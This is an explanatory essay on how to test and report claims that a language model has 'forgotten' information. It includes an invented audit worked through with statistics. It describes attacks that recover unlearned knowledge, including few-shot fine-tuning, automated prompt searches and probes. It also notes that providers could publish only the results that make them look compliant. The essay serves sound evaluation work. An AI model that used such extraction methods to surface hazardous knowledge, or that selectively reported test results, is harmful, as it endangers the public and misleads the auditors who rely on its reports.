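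Theft has the same effect, so a company that keeps its weights private has to judge how likely a theft is and how much harm the information could do. It might accept the risk for a list of old postcodes, but even a small chance of theft could justify testing the weights for knowledge about pathogens.

Hu and colleagues argue that outside auditors must inspect a model's internals, and that studying only its behaviour is far from adequate. Their attack on postcodes that a model was supposed to have forgotten needed the probabilities of characters the model was very unlikely to choose. Many services don't reveal those probabilities.

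Testers also have a practical reason to attack the weights of a private model. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that fine-tuning attacks tend to recover at least as much as prompts or probes. If so, a fine-tuning test that recovers nothing is also evidence that jailbreaks the tester never tried would fail. But even when fine-tuning recovers facts, users of a well-run service may still have no way to get them, so requiring every developer's model to resist fine-tuning would reject some products that are safe to use.

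### When only the training record will do

A failed attack is evidence only about that attack, and a better one might succeed. If a developer has records showing that a model was trained without certain documents, better attacks won't change that fact. Yoon, Jun and No want to reserve "machine unlearning" for results that match retraining. There is a case for being equally strict about "forgotten", because most readers will take it to mean that the information is gone.

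A strict rule would also make it harder for a provider to choose convenient evidence. In *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) cite work in which a model passed one test of unlearning and failed another. They warn that a provider could publish only the results that make it look compliant.

For a complaint about the use of personal data without consent, Bogen and colleagues note, suppressing outputs might not be a relevant remedy.

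But "forgotten" can mislead people about a retrained model too, if it learned the same fact elsewhere. "Trained without these documents" is more accurate.

### What a threat model settles

The RMU model that Łucki and colleagues attacked seemed to have forgotten hazardous biology until they fine-tuned it on five examples. People who consider output tests sufficient and people who insist on attacking the weights can both accept this finding. They disagree largely because the first group is thinking of a chatbot's users and the second of people who have downloaded the model, so the developer can resolve much of the disagreement by stating who the attacker is.

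Deeb and Roger match tests to attackers. For ordinary use, they suggest measuring how often the model reveals the information by accident. If the attacker knows some of the forgotten material and has little computing power, they suggest measuring how much computing power it takes to train the model to be useful again. Their own test, which uses held-out facts, is for attackers who don't know the information and might use any method to get it.

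People can accept the same threat model and agree that up to 9% of the facts may have survived, but still disagree about whether that is acceptable. The answer depends on the harm those facts could do, which the test doesn't measure.

People can disagree about how much ten failed attacks reveal about whether an eleventh will work. Evaluators can use statistics to generalise from a random sample of questions to similar ones, but attacks aren't a random sample, so there is no accepted way to calculate the chance that a new one will succeed.

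People can also disagree about what the reference model should be. Bogen and colleagues ask whether someone's request that a company delete photographs of them should also cover family photographs, or pictures in which the person is only in the background. Two auditors could answer differently, build different reference models and reach different verdicts about the same unlearned model.

And some objections, like Dorian's to a model that stores a false accusation about him, have nothing to do with attackers.

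### An invented audit

The company, model and results in this example are invented, but the calculations apply to real audits.

A software company trained its language model on a customer's confidential files. The files contained 785 unrelated facts, such as which of four suppliers makes a certain part. The customer has since left and wants the model to forget these facts. The company has run an unlearning method and now wants to keep offering the model online and to publish its weights.

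It still has a copy of the model from before it added the files. Going back to that copy would mean losing six months of other training, but the copy can serve as a reference model. Before any testing, the company and an outside auditor agree on two claims:

> **Output claim:** When someone asks an ordinary question about one of the 785 facts through our service, the answer reveals the fact less than 1% of the time.
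>
> **Weights claim:** An attacker with the weights, 628 of the facts and $5,000 of computing cannot score more than 10 percentage points above the reference model on four-option multiple-choice questions about the other 157 facts.

The 10-point margin allows for differences due to chance.

The auditor first checks that the model knew the material before unlearning. It answered 90% of the questions correctly, compared with 26% for the reference model.

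To test the output claim, the auditor questions the model 300 times. Each time, they pick a fact and a wording at random and ask in a new conversation. They read every answer, and none reveals the fact.

If the true leak rate is p, the chance of seeing no leaks in 300 independent attempts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%.

If about 300 attempts produce no leak, the auditor can be 95% confident that the leak rate is below about 1%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one leak more than 95% of the time. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/n, where n is the number of attempts without a leak.

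*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this rule for drug trials in which no patient had a suspected side effect, and also recommends checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for one. The auditor's test needs the same check. If the auditor had used a grading program that missed one leak in five, the limit would have been about 1.25%, and the test would not have supported the claim.

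The usual formula for error bars fails when a test finds no leaks. It uses the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n), which is zero when the observed leak rate p is zero, and this would imply that a leak is impossible. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against formulas like this one that rely on the central limit theorem, because many tests of language models are small and their questions are often related.

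*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) instead uses an exact limit, which works for any number of leaks. With one leak in 300 attempts, the limit would be about 1.6%. The paper applies it to repeated answers to a single prompt, so it covers only that prompt. The invented auditor's limit covers a random mixture of facts and ordinary wordings, but not jailbreaks.

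It is also weak evidence about any one fact. If one of the 785 facts leaked in half the answers about it, 300 attempts would have only a 17% chance of exposing the leak. A leak rate just under 1% could still mean almost 1,000 leaks in 100,000 questions. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 attempts without a leak.

To test the claim about the weights, the auditor uses LoRA to fine-tune the model on questions about 628 of the facts. The model then answers 39 of the 157 held-out questions correctly, or about 25%, which is the score expected from guessing.

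The standard error of that score is √(0.25 × 0.75/157), or about 3.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 18% to 32%. The usual formula works well enough here because the score isn't close to zero. If the model knows a share k of the facts and guesses the rest, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4.

An accuracy of 32% corresponds to a k of about 9%. So although the model scored no better than chance, it could still know about 14 of the 157 facts. Repeating the test with each group of 157 held out in turn would lower the limit to about 4% but take five rounds of fine-tuning.

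The auditor then tries other attacks, giving the reference model the same treatment each time:

| Attack | Unlearned model | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, questions only | 25% | 26% |
| Automated search for a prompt | 27% | 27% |
| LoRA fine-tuning on questions | 25% | 25% |
| Full fine-tuning on questions | 29% | 27% |
| Full fine-tuning on plain statements of the facts | 52% | 29% |

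After the last attack, the unlearned model gets 82 questions right and the reference model gets 45. The difference is about 24 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly 13 to 34. Even the low end is above the agreed margin, so the weights claim is false. If the formula uses the reference model's 29% instead of the 25% for guessing, it estimates that about a third of the held-out facts were still recoverable.

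The company can keep offering the model online and make the output claim for its service. It shouldn't publish the weights or tell the customer that the facts are gone. If it wants to publish a model, it could start from the saved copy and repeat the six months of training without the customer's files.

### Why the strongest attack counts

The invented model averaged less than 5 points above the reference across the five rows, which would have met the weights claim. But an attacker who has the weights can run all five attacks and keep the best result. A company could also lower the average by adding attacks it knew would fail.

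Deeb and Roger build this into their definition of a good unlearning method, which should make the following number as small as possible:

max over attacks [average accuracy on the held-out facts].

The average is over random choices of which facts to hold out, since that choice is a matter of luck. The maximum is over attacks, because an attacker can choose which one to use. Nobody can try every attack, so the strongest one in an audit gives only a lower bound on what someone could recover.

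Xu and colleagues propose a similarly strict rule. A model passes only if leakage stays below a preset limit on every route to the information, under every listed attack and at every planned time. The model's other abilities and behaviour must also stay within preset limits after unlearning. A developer can't turn a failure into a pass by later declaring the failed part out of scope.

With enough attacks, one will do well by luck, which can make the highest score misleading. If 20 unrelated attacks all left a model guessing on 157 questions, the best would score about 31% on average. The auditor can allow for this by running the same attacks on the reference model and comparing the two highest scores, or by choosing the strongest attack using one group of facts and measuring it on another.

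Running an attack on the reference model also shows how much the attack contributes by itself. Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a small Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it had memorised the answers. They used seven of the questions to search for a prompt that worked well on this copy. They then gave the prompt to the ordinary model, whose score on the whole test rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

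The researchers take this as evidence that a prompt can carry answers into a model. Some of the improvement might instead have come from knowledge the ordinary model already had but hadn't used. Testing the prompt on a model that had never learned the material would help separate the two explanations.

A saved copy like the one in the invented audit is an imperfect reference because it has had less training. If it is worse at answering questions in general, the gap between the models will exaggerate how much has survived. The auditor should check that both models do about equally well on unrelated questions.

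### Wording that matches the evidence

The wording of a claim should promise no more than the tests support:

| Wording | Access needed | Tests | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Does not answer direct questions about X" | Prompts | Plain questions, each asked many times | The original model, to show that it knew X |
| "Rarely reveals X in ordinary use" | The whole product | Varied wordings and languages, with a limit on the leak rate | The original model, plus a reference model if X is guessable |
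| "Resisted these attempts to extract X through the service" | The whole product, including any probabilities it returns | Jailbreaks and automated prompt searches within a stated budget | The same attacks on a reference model |
| "These probes did not find X" | Weights and activations | Several kinds of probe, and activation patching | The same probes on a reference model, and shuffled answers |
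| "These attacks did not recover X from the weights" | Weights and part of the forget set | Fine-tuning with held-out facts, in several formats | The original and reference models after the same training |
| "Behaves like a model that never learned X" | Weights of all the models | Comparisons of answers, probabilities and internal states | Several reference models, to show how much they normally differ |
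| "Was trained without this material" | Training data, code and logs | A search for copies, and a check that the recorded training took place | None, but a stated rule for what counts as a copy |

The rows are not a ranking, so strong evidence for one may not support another.

The table omits "the model has forgotten X" because no set of tests could establish everything readers might take it to mean. A developer who wants to use the word "forgotten" can put it in a headline and state the narrower claim directly below.

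### What a report should disclose

The invented company could summarise its audit like this:

> We fixed the claims on 30 October and tested the model from 2 to 20 November. The report gives the hash of the model's weights. Our staff listed the 785 facts. An outside laboratory, which we paid, chose and ran the attacks without seeing the 157 held-out answers. It spent $4,600 of its $5,000 computing budget. The laboratory found no leaks when it asked 300 ordinary questions through our service. One of its four attacks on the weights recovered about a third of the held-out facts, so our claim about the weights failed. The report includes all the results. The laboratory did not test jailbreaks against the service, or any language except English. We will test again after any further training, and by 20 May at the latest.

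The company sets the pass marks before it sees the results so that it can't adjust them to fit. It lists the failed attacks because a reader who sees only the successful one can't tell how hard the laboratory searched. For the same reason, the report should give the search budget, including hours of skilled work as well as the cost of computing.

A claim that a model has forgotten something should also identify what nobody tested. Xu and colleagues suggest reporting the share of planned routes to the information that the auditor tested and the share that passed. If an auditor planned ten routes, tested eight and found no leak in seven, the figures would be 80% and 70%. But a company could raise both figures by splitting one easy route into several, so readers still need the full list of routes.

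A single overall score can hide an important result. In one comparison of unlearning methods that Xu and colleagues discuss, gradient difference strongly suppressed the target material but scored badly on privacy. It ranked higher when the overall score excluded privacy.

The report should also give results separately for each question format. In one test by Feng and colleagues, a prompt attack scored 53.9% when they compared the probabilities of the answer letters, but 26.3% when they checked what the model wrote. The report can also state how many forgotten facts the tester trained on, and for how long, to show how much information the attack could have added.

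Readers need to know who chose the attacks, who paid for the testing and whether the developer could block publication of the results. A developer can test its own model competently, but it has a reason to stop testing once the results look good. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) describes an auditor who works for an outside authority, such as a regulator, and has the forget set and the model's weights from before and after unlearning.

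Hu and colleagues describe an auditor who knows the unlearning method and the questions about the forgotten material, but not the answers. Such an auditor is less likely to pass the answers to the model by accident. An audit can have one team attack the unlearned model without the answers while another, with full access, checks the original model and scores the results.

If the forgotten material is dangerous, publishing every detail of the tests could help attackers. The developer can instead publish the kinds of attack, budgets and scores, and give the prompts that worked and the training settings to a regulator or another laboratory.

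Audit results also go out of date. Xu and colleagues recommend testing again after fine-tuning the model, merging it with another, handling further requests to forget, or rebuilding the index that a product searches. A tester should also repeat the audit when researchers publish a stronger attack, and at fixed intervals even if nothing seems to have changed, because the same budget may allow a stronger attack later.

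In the studies that Xu and colleagues compared, such later checks were much less common than tests of immediate forgetting. If a private model fails a retest, its developer can repair or withdraw it. A developer that has published the weights can't recall the copies, but it can withdraw the claim and warn the people who relied on it.
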